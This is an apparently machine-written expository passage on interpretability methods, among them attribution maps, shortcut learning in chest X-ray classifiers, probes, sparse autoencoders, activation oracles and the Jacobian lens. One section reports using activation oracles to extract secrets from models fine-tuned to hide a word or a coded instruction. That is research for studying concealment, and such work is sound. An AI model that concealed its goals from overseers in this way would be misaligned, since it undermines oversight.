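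In the physics example, the networks received the energies and momenta of an electron and a positron and had to tell whether the pair came from a photon or from a hypothetical heavy particle, the Z′. In one version of the theory, the Z′ interacts equally with left-handed and right-handed particles, as the photon does, so the pair's mass should be the only difference. Planing the mass lowered the deep network's AUC from 0.989 to 0.494. In another version, the Z′ interacts only with left-handed particles, and planing the mass left the linear network with an AUC of 0.627. The remaining distributions showed that the electron's rapidity, which reflects how closely a particle's path follows the beam, was usually larger in magnitude than the positron's. Planing both the mass and this difference in rapidity reduced the linear network's AUC to 0.524 and the deep network's to 0.532. The last few hundredths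 above 0.5 could be physics or noise from the histogram bins.

In *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*, Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014) studied this question by adding information rather than removing it. For one task involving hypothetical Higgs bosons, they trained classifiers on 21 low-level detector quantities, on 7 high-level masses, or on all 28.

| Classifier | 21 detector quantities | 7 derived masses | All 28 |
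|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
| Deep network | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.885 |

The derived masses raised the shallow network's AUC by 0.083 and the deep network's by only 0.005. The deep network also did better with the detector quantities than with the masses, so those quantities must contain useful information that the seven masses leave out, though the experiment does not identify it. Depth seems to have mattered more than size, because a shallow network with 10,000 hidden units and slightly more parameters than the deep one reached an AUC of only 0.790. On a second task involving supersymmetric particles, all the methods scored within a few hundredths of each other, and there was probably less for a deep network to discover.

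These scores show that the deep network had information equivalent to the derived masses, but it could have ranked the events well without calculating any masses. Chang and colleagues also point out that two nearly equal scores are hard to compare, because a small difference may be real or may be noise. A fall from 0.989 to 0.494 is less likely to be noise.

Planing can still mislead when inputs are correlated. Suppose 80% of the objects with label 1 are red, 20% of those with label 0 are red, and shape goes with colour (round with red, square with blue) in 90% of objects whatever the label. A model that uses only shape is right 74% of the time. Planing colour makes half of each class red, which also makes half of each class round, so the model's accuracy drops to 50%. An engineer could wrongly conclude that it had used colour. Deleting the colour column instead can cause the opposite error.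 A model that had used only colour, with 80% accuracy, can switch to shape when she retrains it and still get 74%, so colour looks unimportant. Because both procedures involve training a new model, they measure what information the data contain more directly than what the original model used.

### Altering one input at a time

The engineer can study the original model by changing its input and leaving its weights alone. She covers a patch of an image, or replaces one value with a value from another case, and records how much the output changes. For a coloured-objects model with a weight of 0.7 on red and 0.3 on circle, changing a red circle to a red square lowers the output from 1 to 0.7, and changing it to a blue circle lowers it to 0.3. A contrastive stress test does this for one suspected feature, whereas this method does it for every part of the input.

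A researcher who changes one feature at a time can miss features when either one alone is enough to produce the output. Suppose a model scores colour as 1 for red and shape as 1 for a circle, then returns the larger score. It returns 1 for a red circle, and still returns 1 if she changes only the colour or only the shape. She would have to change both to see that the model uses them.

The altered inputs may also be unlike anything in the training data, which contained no red squares and no X-rays with a grey rectangle over one lung. A linear model behaves predictably on such inputs, but a deep network may not. It may react to the edge of the rectangle rather than to the loss of what the rectangle covers. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained diagnostic classifiers on chest X-rays with everything blanked out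 except the lungs and a margin around them. On X-rays from a different source, the AUC was 0.696, compared with 0.742 for whole images. Cropping to a rectangle around the lungs, which leaves no artificial edge, gave 0.738. They warn that models can use mask edges as shortcuts, but masking also removes more of the image than cropping does, which could explain some of the drop in AUC.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) defends the use of unnatural inputs for some purposes. Finding out what a model computes requires separating features that always occur together. If colour and shape always occur together in the data, for example, only an unnatural input can separate them. Inputs should stay realistic when the aim is to learn about the relation in the data. This distinction answers the objection to unnatural inputs for models that behave smoothly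 between and beyond their training examples. It helps less for a deep network, where it is hard to tell whether the output changed because a feature was missing or because the image was strange.

### Attribution maps

Altering 50,000 pixels one by one takes 50,000 runs of the network. Backpropagation can compute the slope of the output with respect to every pixel in a single pass. A picture of these slopes, often called a saliency map, is the simplest attribution map. However, a slope only describes the effect of very small changes, so an input can matter a great deal and still have a slope of zero if the output has already levelled off.

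Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017 to deal with this. The user picks a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and averages the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input x. The attribution to input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

where f is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).

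In the exclusive-or network y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), the attributions for the input (1, 1) depend on the baseline. With (0, 0) as the baseline, both slopes are 1 on the first half of the line from the baseline to the input. On the second half, the second hidden unit becomes active and both slopes are −1. The halves cancel, so x₁ and x₂ each get an attribution of 0. With (1, 0) as the baseline, only x₂ changes along the line and its slope is −1 throughout, so x₂ gets −1 and x₁ gets 0. The plain slopes at (1, 1) are −1 for both inputs.

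Shapley values, which come from game theory, also compare an input with a baseline. An input's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over all the orders of switching the inputs from their baseline values to their actual ones. Starting from (0, 0), x₁ adds 1 if it is switched first and subtracts 1 if it is switched second, so its Shapley value is 0, as is that of x₂. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations of switched and unswitched values, so programs usually have to estimate the average from a sample.

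Both methods give zero to two inputs that together determine the output, much as the linear regression did. A single number for each input cannot represent an interaction. An engineer who also examined (1, 0), where both methods give x₁ a value of 1, would notice that something was missing, but this is harder to notice in a map of 50,000 pixels.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. The first check replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, which destroyed its ability to classify. A map that reflects learning should then change. Plain gradients and a method called Grad-CAM passed this check. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on their way back through the network, still produced nearly the same maps, which looked like the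 output of a program that traces edges. A second check compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled ones.

Integrated gradients also seemed to do poorly in some of these comparisons. Two of its inventors, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), replied that Adebayo and colleagues had ignored the signs of the attributions and had counted pixels whose attribution is zero only because they match the baseline. After correcting both points, they found no correlation between the maps of the trained and random networks, though they conceded that it was unclear how well people looking at the maps would see the difference. Binder and colleagues (2023) objected to the check itself. When only the upper layers are random, strong activations from the lower layers still tend to have a large effect on the output, so a correct map should stay partly the same, whereas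 a map of pure noise can score very well.

These replies are good reasons not to rank methods by the randomisation check. But an individual map that looks the same for a trained and an untrained network still can't be evidence of what training added.

### Pneumonia detectors and the hospital shortcut

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The records listed signs of pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

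A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both. Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The combined AUC could be higher than either hospital's because over nine in ten of the combined pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, while about four in five of the others came from NIH. Ranking patients only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861.

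To test whether the difference between hospitals caused this pattern, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals. Like planing, the balanced set removes the hospital's value as a predictor, but it does so by selecting patients instead of weighting them.

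| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, new images from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on images from the same two hospitals. This is shortcut learning, and it improved results on ordinary held-out data. The drop in performance on the Indiana images is less certain than the gain at the original hospitals, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals are wide.

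Zech and colleagues trained a network, separate from their pneumonia detector, to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. They then divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each and calculated how strongly each region pointed to NIH. On average, 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The corners were especially influential, and the researchers could see a metal token there, which technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. Because these results come from the network that recognised hospitals, they show which signals were available to the pneumonia detector, not which ones it used.

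Testing at another hospital doesn't expose every shortcut. Zech and colleagues mention that many X-rays of collapsed lungs show the chest tube inserted as treatment. A network that detects tubes could do well at any hospital and still miss untreated patients. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could tell ward images from emergency department images perfectly. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia. The researchers noticed that the emergency images had inverted colours only when they looked through them by hand.

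### Recorded race in X-rays

In the pneumonia study, people could recognise at least some of the cues once they knew where to look. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, describe a case in which people could not recognise the cues. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from several kinds of scan, a task generally considered impossible for radiologists. One network identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.982 on a large set of chest X-rays and 0.962 on a set from elsewhere.

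The researchers then tried to find the cue by elimination. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and disease labels reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. The networks still reached about 0.95 after the researchers clipped the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density. Networks trained on a ninth of the image usually did almost as well as those trained on all of it. Performance also stayed high when the researchers filtered out broad shapes and kept only fine detail, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Heavier damage lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80 on noisy images and between 0.64 and 0.72 on blurred ones.

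A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75, which fits less well with the conclusion that disease does not explain the effect. Equalising the distribution usually means discarding images, which could also lower the score, but the drop is large enough that disease can't be ruled out as an explanation.

Attribution maps did not help. They marked inconsistent regions, and covering those regions lowered the AUC, but it stayed at 0.67 or higher. If the information is spread over the whole image, a radiologist can learn very little from a map of where it lies.

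Later studies have looked for ordinary explanations. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound videos across institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate, transferred poorly, and seemed to depend on known confounders. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, so the effect isn't limited to images.

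A network that can predict race when trained to do so doesn't necessarily use race when trained to diagnose disease. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the X-ray study, addressed this by freezing a network trained only to detect disease and training a new final layer to predict race from its activations. The new layer reached an AUC of 0.86. Sutariya and Petersen did much the same with a network trained on one frontal image per patient and got 0.639, but they used more racial groups and a test set balanced by disease, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered their AUC from 0.623 to 0.593 on outside data and made no clear difference on data from the original source. They also cite earlier work in which single-disease classifiers carried about as much information about race as a network trained on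 everyday photographs, which suggests that learning to diagnose had added little of that information.

Gichoya and colleagues write that models appear to use their ability to recognise race to produce different outcomes for different groups. Their experiments don't establish this, and they acknowledge that they did not measure any new disparities. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined the outcomes of 299 chest X-ray models on two datasets. None had a significant racial difference in AUC, but 259 models on one dataset and 140 on the other had significant racial differences in how often they flagged patients who did not have the condition. The models therefore ranked patients about equally well within each group, but a single cut-off for everyone produced more false alarms in some groups than in others. The median gap in false alarms was similar whether models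 were pretrained on reports without demographic terms (9.2 percentage points) or on reports that named the patient's race, sex and age band (10.2). These gaps could come from a racial shortcut, but also from differences between the groups in health or in how hospitals image them.

Gim argues that trust based on an explanation requires access to the learned structures that produce the output, not just accurate prediction. How much of this access an attribution map provides depends on the inputs. In 2020, the developers of AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein structure, used integrated gradients to see which pairs of amino acids influenced a predicted distance. For amino acids in direct contact, the most influential pairs lay within or between the local structures, such as helices, that contained them. Because each input was a pair of amino acids that a biologist could name, she could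 learn something about what the network's evidence was from seeing where it lay.

Pixels have no such names, so someone has to supply a description. *RadDiff* (2026) presents a program that compares two sets of medical images and describes their differences in ordinary language. Its developers trained a network to predict race from 15,000 chest X-rays, applied the program to images it had confidently classified as White or Asian, and concluded that non-biological confounders largely drive such predictions. The differences the program describes are useful candidates for what the network relies on, but two sets of images can differ in many ways, and the network may use only some of them.

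## Reading what the model represents internally

An attribution map shows where in the input the evidence is, but the engineer still has to describe what is there. She can also look at the network's activations, which may already combine thousands of pixels or several words into something she could name. But activations are just numbers, and a large language model produces thousands of them for every token at every layer. Methods for reading activations differ in how much she has to guess beforehand about what they represent.

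### Probes

A probe is a small model that learns to predict a named quantity from a network's activations while the network's own weights stay fixed. The layer that Banerjee and colleagues added to a frozen disease classifier, to see whether its activations carried information about race, was a probe. The engineer runs labelled inputs through the network, stores the activations of one layer, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. The linear probe computes

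ŷ = softmax(Ah + b),

where h is the list of activations, A is a table of weights with one row for each possible answer, and b is a list of constants. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

In the first exclusive-or network, a linear probe on the hidden activations can get every row right with the weighted sum h₁ − 2h₂, which no weighted sum of the two inputs can do. The hidden layer adds no information, but it puts the answer in a form that a linear probe can read. It also loses the distinction between the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which produce identical activations, so no probe of any kind can recover which of the two inputs was on.

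A probe with its own hidden layer could compute exclusive-or from the raw inputs, so its success would not be evidence that the network had computed it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to detect this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, from a set of 45 tags, using the activations of an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that it kept wherever it appeared, so "cat" might always be tagged as a verb. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

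| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy on real tags by a tenth of a point and made the probe far better at memorising. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the usual remedy at the time, left this probe's selectivity at about 4. Measuring selectivity can also change how layers compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that it makes it easier to tell which word is present.

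*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because a word's random tag stays the same in every sentence, whereas the real tag of "love" depends on whether it is a noun or a verb there. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it a poor imitation of language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity ranked probes wrongly. Its method, which puts the probing question to the language model as a prompt, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe, although other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity assumes that the activations can't help with a random task. This is probably false here, because activations that identify the word provide most of what a probe needs to predict the word's random tag.

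*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, rather than by accuracy. The total includes the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that memorises needs a long description, so it scores badly even if it makes no mistakes. This removes the need to tune the probe's size by hand.

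Researchers can also design a control to test for a shortcut they suspect the probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on two language models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes outperformed their controls, by an average AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

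*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the property. Even then, the network may not use that property. A probe can also test only for a quantity that someone has already thought of, such as the positions of the pieces for a network trained on Othello games.

### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that has learned to answer questions about activations. The engineer still has to think of a question, but she needs no labelled examples of the answer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. The copy receives a prompt with a question and some placeholder tokens, and after its second layer the program adds the activations to be read at those placeholders:

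h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

where h is the copy's own activation at the placeholder, v is the activation from the model under study, and ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. The scaling gives both parts equal weight. Training used about a million examples. Some asked about instructions that the model under study had received, others asked yes–no questions such as whether a film review was positive, and the rest asked for the tokens just before or after the activation.

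Researchers can score an oracle only on cases where they know what the activations should contain. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that others had fine-tuned to help users guess a secret word without stating it. Given activations from prompts that did not mention the word, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. For models that follow a coded instruction without revealing it, the figures were 59% and 52%. On one of the three kinds of secret tested, a user could do better than with methods that used internals by starting a message with words such as "The secret is" and letting the model continue.

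*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can give right answers for the wrong reason. An activation from the end of a film review carries traces of the wording, so the oracle might reconstruct the review and work out the sentiment itself. Its answer would then be no evidence that the original model had represented the sentiment. The secret-word test is harder to pass this way because the word isn't in the text.

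An oracle's answers also depend on how the user words the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found that simple rewording changed the scores by up to ten points in either direction. One oracle, when asked about an answer on bypassing electronic locks, confidently made up an unrelated reason involving memorable brand names. They trained these oracles on a single narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse. The model that supplies the training activations may also matter. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained otherwise identical oracles on activations from an ordinary model and from versions of it that withhold a secret word, and reports blind spots for particular concepts.

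### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder requires no question. It rests on the hypothesis that a network represents each feature of its input as a direction in the space of activations, and that it can fit in more features than it has units because only a few are present at once. A single unit then takes part in many features, and inspecting units one by one is confusing. The autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of directions and rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of them:

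f = max(0, Wₑh + bₑ) (the encoder)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d (the decoder)

Here h is the activation, f contains the strength of every feature on the list, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The columns of W_d are the directions. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ,

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and the designer chooses λ to balance the two. She also keeps every direction at length 1, since the autoencoder could otherwise escape the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Some newer versions drop the penalty and simply keep the few largest strengths.

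Suppose an activation has two numbers and the list has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions and no constants. For h = (3, 0), its three sums are 3, 0 and −1.8, so f = (3, 0, 0) and the decoder returns (3, 0). For h = (−3, −4), the sums are −3, −4 and 5, so f = (0, 0, 5) and the decoder returns (−3, −4). With λ = 0.1, the penalty for the second activation is 0.5. A list with the four directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) would also rebuild (−3, −4) exactly, but it would need strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 0.7. If that activation is common, training favours the first list, which can represent it with a single direction.

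Two numbers can represent three features only if the features rarely occur together. If the first and third features in the example occur together, their sum is (0, −4), and the encoder returns f = (0, 0, 3.2). It misses the first feature and reduces the third from 5 to 3.2, giving a squared error of 5.76.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. Researchers have since trained sparse autoencoders on much larger models.

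### Giving the features names

Training produces numbered features with no names. To label feature 3, the engineer runs a large collection of text through the model, gathers the passages on which the feature is strongest, and looks for what they have in common. With a hundred thousand features, she has to leave this to a language model. To check a label, engineers commonly show it to a second language model, have it predict how strong the feature will be on new passages, and compare the predictions with the real strengths.

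A label based on the strongest examples can be wrong because those examples share more than one property. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, studied this for single units in image classifiers, where the labelling problem is the same. They took the 20 images that activated a unit most, cropped each to the region responsible, sorted the crops into groups, and matched each group to concepts from a fixed list. They then used an image generator to make new pictures of each concept and counted how often the unit responded strongly. The top images for one unit suggested both small round whiskers and a curly dense coat. The unit responded strongly to 26% of the new whisker pictures and 98% of the new coat pictures.

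On one network, labels from this procedure activated their units 86% of the time on average, against 58% for an earlier method with the same list of concepts. The procedure discards units with no distinctive response, which may explain part of the gain. It also can't detect a label that is too narrow. For example, a unit that responds to every dog would pass the test for "curly dense coat" if the generator drew dogs for that label.

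### The case against sparse autoencoders

Three findings from 2025 changed how researchers regard these feature lists. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. The resulting features scored about as well on automatic interpretability tests as those from trained models. A random network still preserves much of the structure of its input, including which word it received, so a feature that responds to one word can be real without reflecting anything the network learned. The saliency maps that looked the same for trained and untrained networks had a similar fault.

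One reply is that any feature that is easy to describe scores well on the tests, and that features for abstract ideas should be much rarer in a random network. That seems right, but it means a high score shows little until someone runs the same test on random weights.

The second finding came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. When the team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, linear probes on the raw activations did better than probes on the autoencoder's features, especially for kinds of request that were absent from the training data. Peng, Movva and colleagues replied in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that this comparison does not test what an unlabelled method is most useful for, because investigators can name and label harmful intent in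 advance, as a probe requires. The reply is fair, but defenders still have to show that autoencoders find things nobody had named.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose retrained an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on the same language model, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the features were shared across runs. A longer feature list also tends to split a broad feature into several narrower ones. Large autoencoders are therefore underspecified, like the small example above, in which two lists rebuilt the same activation exactly. An engineer can retrain the autoencoder and give more weight to features that recur, but she can't treat the list as an inventory of what the model represents, because the model may represent a concept that has no feature on the list.

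Researchers still use sparse autoencoders but now expect less of them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) call them a valuable tool and introduce a new version. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use sparse autoencoder features to cross-check other readings, although access to them did not reliably help automated investigators in an audit. On this evidence, sparse autoencoders are a reasonable source of hypotheses but provide weak support for conclusions.

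### Descriptions in ordinary language

A natural language autoencoder has the same aim of rebuilding the activation, but uses sentences in place of a numbered list. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start from two copies of the model under study. The first, V, turns an activation into a text of fewer than 500 tokens. The second, R, turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

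‖h − R(V(h))‖².

R learns by ordinary gradient descent, and V by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely when they lead to better reconstructions. This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, and in some early runs they became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries of the text that had produced the activations.

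Reconstruction quality is measured as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a method that always returns the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. It was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training, so the descriptions still missed between a fifth and two fifths of the variation.

V and R could achieve good reconstruction through a private code. To look for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The fraction explained fell only a little, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information. They also scored the descriptions in five settings where they could anticipate what the activation contained. Results improved during training, sometimes only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%.

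The descriptions also include made-up details. On a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. A language model checked the descriptions' claims against the passages and found a substantial share of them false. That share stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Statements about the general theme were right more often than names and quotations. Claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable than claims that appeared once. Deleting a true claim from a description usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

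All these checks test statements about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. Statements about what the model is computing can't be checked this way, and their error rate is unknown. V also starts as a copy of the model, so part of a description may come from facts stored in V's weights rather than from the activation it received.

Descriptions of a model's internal representations can still raise possibilities that no one would have thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English requests in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to training examples in which the questions had been translated but the answers had not.

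### What a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of an activation that corresponds to words the model might produce. They calculate how a small change in each number at layer ℓ would change each number at the last layer, for the same token and for later ones. They average these slopes over many positions in a thousand texts:

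J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ].

The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by J_ℓ and then by W_U, the matrix the model uses to turn its last layer into scores for the next token. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are the reading. Because J_ℓ is averaged over contexts, the reading reflects what such an activation generally disposes the model to say rather than what is peculiar to one context. An older method, the logit lens, skips J_ℓ and works less well in the earlier layers.

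Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The lens returns "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

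The researchers then measured how much of each activation these word directions account for. About 25 of them are active at a time in the middle layers, and together they never explain more than 10% of the variance. For a typical concept, this verbalizable part contains 6% to 7% of the variance. In one test, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. When the researchers swapped the verbalizable part of one concept for that of another, the new item entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. This happened in 5% of trials when they swapped the remainder instead, with a change of the same size.

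The lens is defined by effects on the model's words, so some of this gap follows from that definition. The two-step questions are a stronger test because the model never says the intermediate concept. On those questions, swapping the verbalizable part changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the verbalizable part at later layers.

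Much of what the model can do does not depend on the representations that the lens reads. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal representations. When asked to name a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model continued text with lines of a fixed width and broke them at about the right column. This requires some record of how many characters a line contains, yet the lens returned no numbers. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and changing them changed its answer but not where it broke lines in the first task.

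The researchers also removed the ten strongest word directions at each token. Performance barely dropped on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions, but accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero under the heaviest version of the removal. Sparse autoencoder features that lie outside the verbalizable part mostly concern low-level grammar and bookkeeping, though the researchers acknowledge that a well-practised harmful habit might lie there too.

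The lens can also return only single tokens, so "prompt injection" (hidden instructions planted in a text) appears as two separate words, and it does not show how concepts relate to each other. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and it is unclear whether the lens fails there or those layers hold nothing the model could put into words. The main measurements come from Anthropic's models, although *J-Space*, an outside account, attempts to reproduce a small example on an open model.

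### Choosing a method and recognising a bad reading

An engineer who can name the quantity she is looking for and label examples of it should start with a linear probe, which takes little compute, and build a control based on the shortcut she most suspects the probe is using. If she can name the quantity but has no labels, she can ask an oracle about it in several wordings. She should also ask an ordinary language model that sees only the text. If that model does as well as the oracle, she can't be sure the activations added anything.

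For a researcher with no hypothesis about a language model, the Jacobian lens is a sensible first step, since each reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer once the averages have been computed. Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders take far more compute to train but can detect concepts that no single word describes. The researcher can then define and test whatever these methods suggest. For instance, if descriptions of a medical chatbot's activations keep mentioning that the user is a child, she can collect matched questions from children and adults and train a probe to separate them.

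| Warning sign | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| A network with random weights gives a similar reading | The pattern comes from the input, and training did not add it |
| The probe does almost as well on its control task | The probe has memorised the labels |
| The feature disappears when the autoencoder is retrained | It depends on the seed or on the length of the list |
| The label fits the strongest examples but fails on new ones | The examples shared a second property |
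| The oracle's answer changes with the wording | It is responding to the question more than to the activation |
| A specific detail appears at one token and not at its neighbours | The describing model has invented it |

Failing to find something in a model's internal representations is weak evidence that it is absent. For example, the Jacobian lens returned no numbers even though the model was breaking its lines in the right place.

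## Testing whether the model has learned a structure we can name

Researchers sometimes know what process produced the data. In a board game, the allowed moves depend on the state of the board, which changes by fixed rules. A planet's positions depend on gravity. If a model was trained only on the moves or the positions, researchers can test whether it has also learned the process behind them. They call such a learned process a world model.

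We can define a world model as a mapping φ from inputs to states. In a board game, the input x is the list of moves so far and the state φ(x) is the position on the board. Players can reach the same position by different orders of moves, so different inputs can map to the same state. The answers to some questions, such as which moves are now legal, depend only on the state, so we can write such an answer as y = g(φ(x)) for some function g.

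A model can predict accurately without using these states. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random keeps no record of the board, but if each column holds 1,000 discs, its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. A model that allowed every legal move and no illegal one after every possible sequence would generate exactly the legal games, but a model that comes very close to this standard may keep no record of the board.

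### Networks trained on Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on colours that may have changed many times since the discs were placed.

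In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of tokens, one for each square played. The network was given no information about the rules, the board, or which squares are neighbours. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained a new network on the rest. The new network's error rate on sequences it had never seen was 0.02%.

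They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than on a network with random weights. A probe with a hidden layer was wrong on 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the random network. The trained network seemed to represent the board, but in a form that a linear probe could not read.

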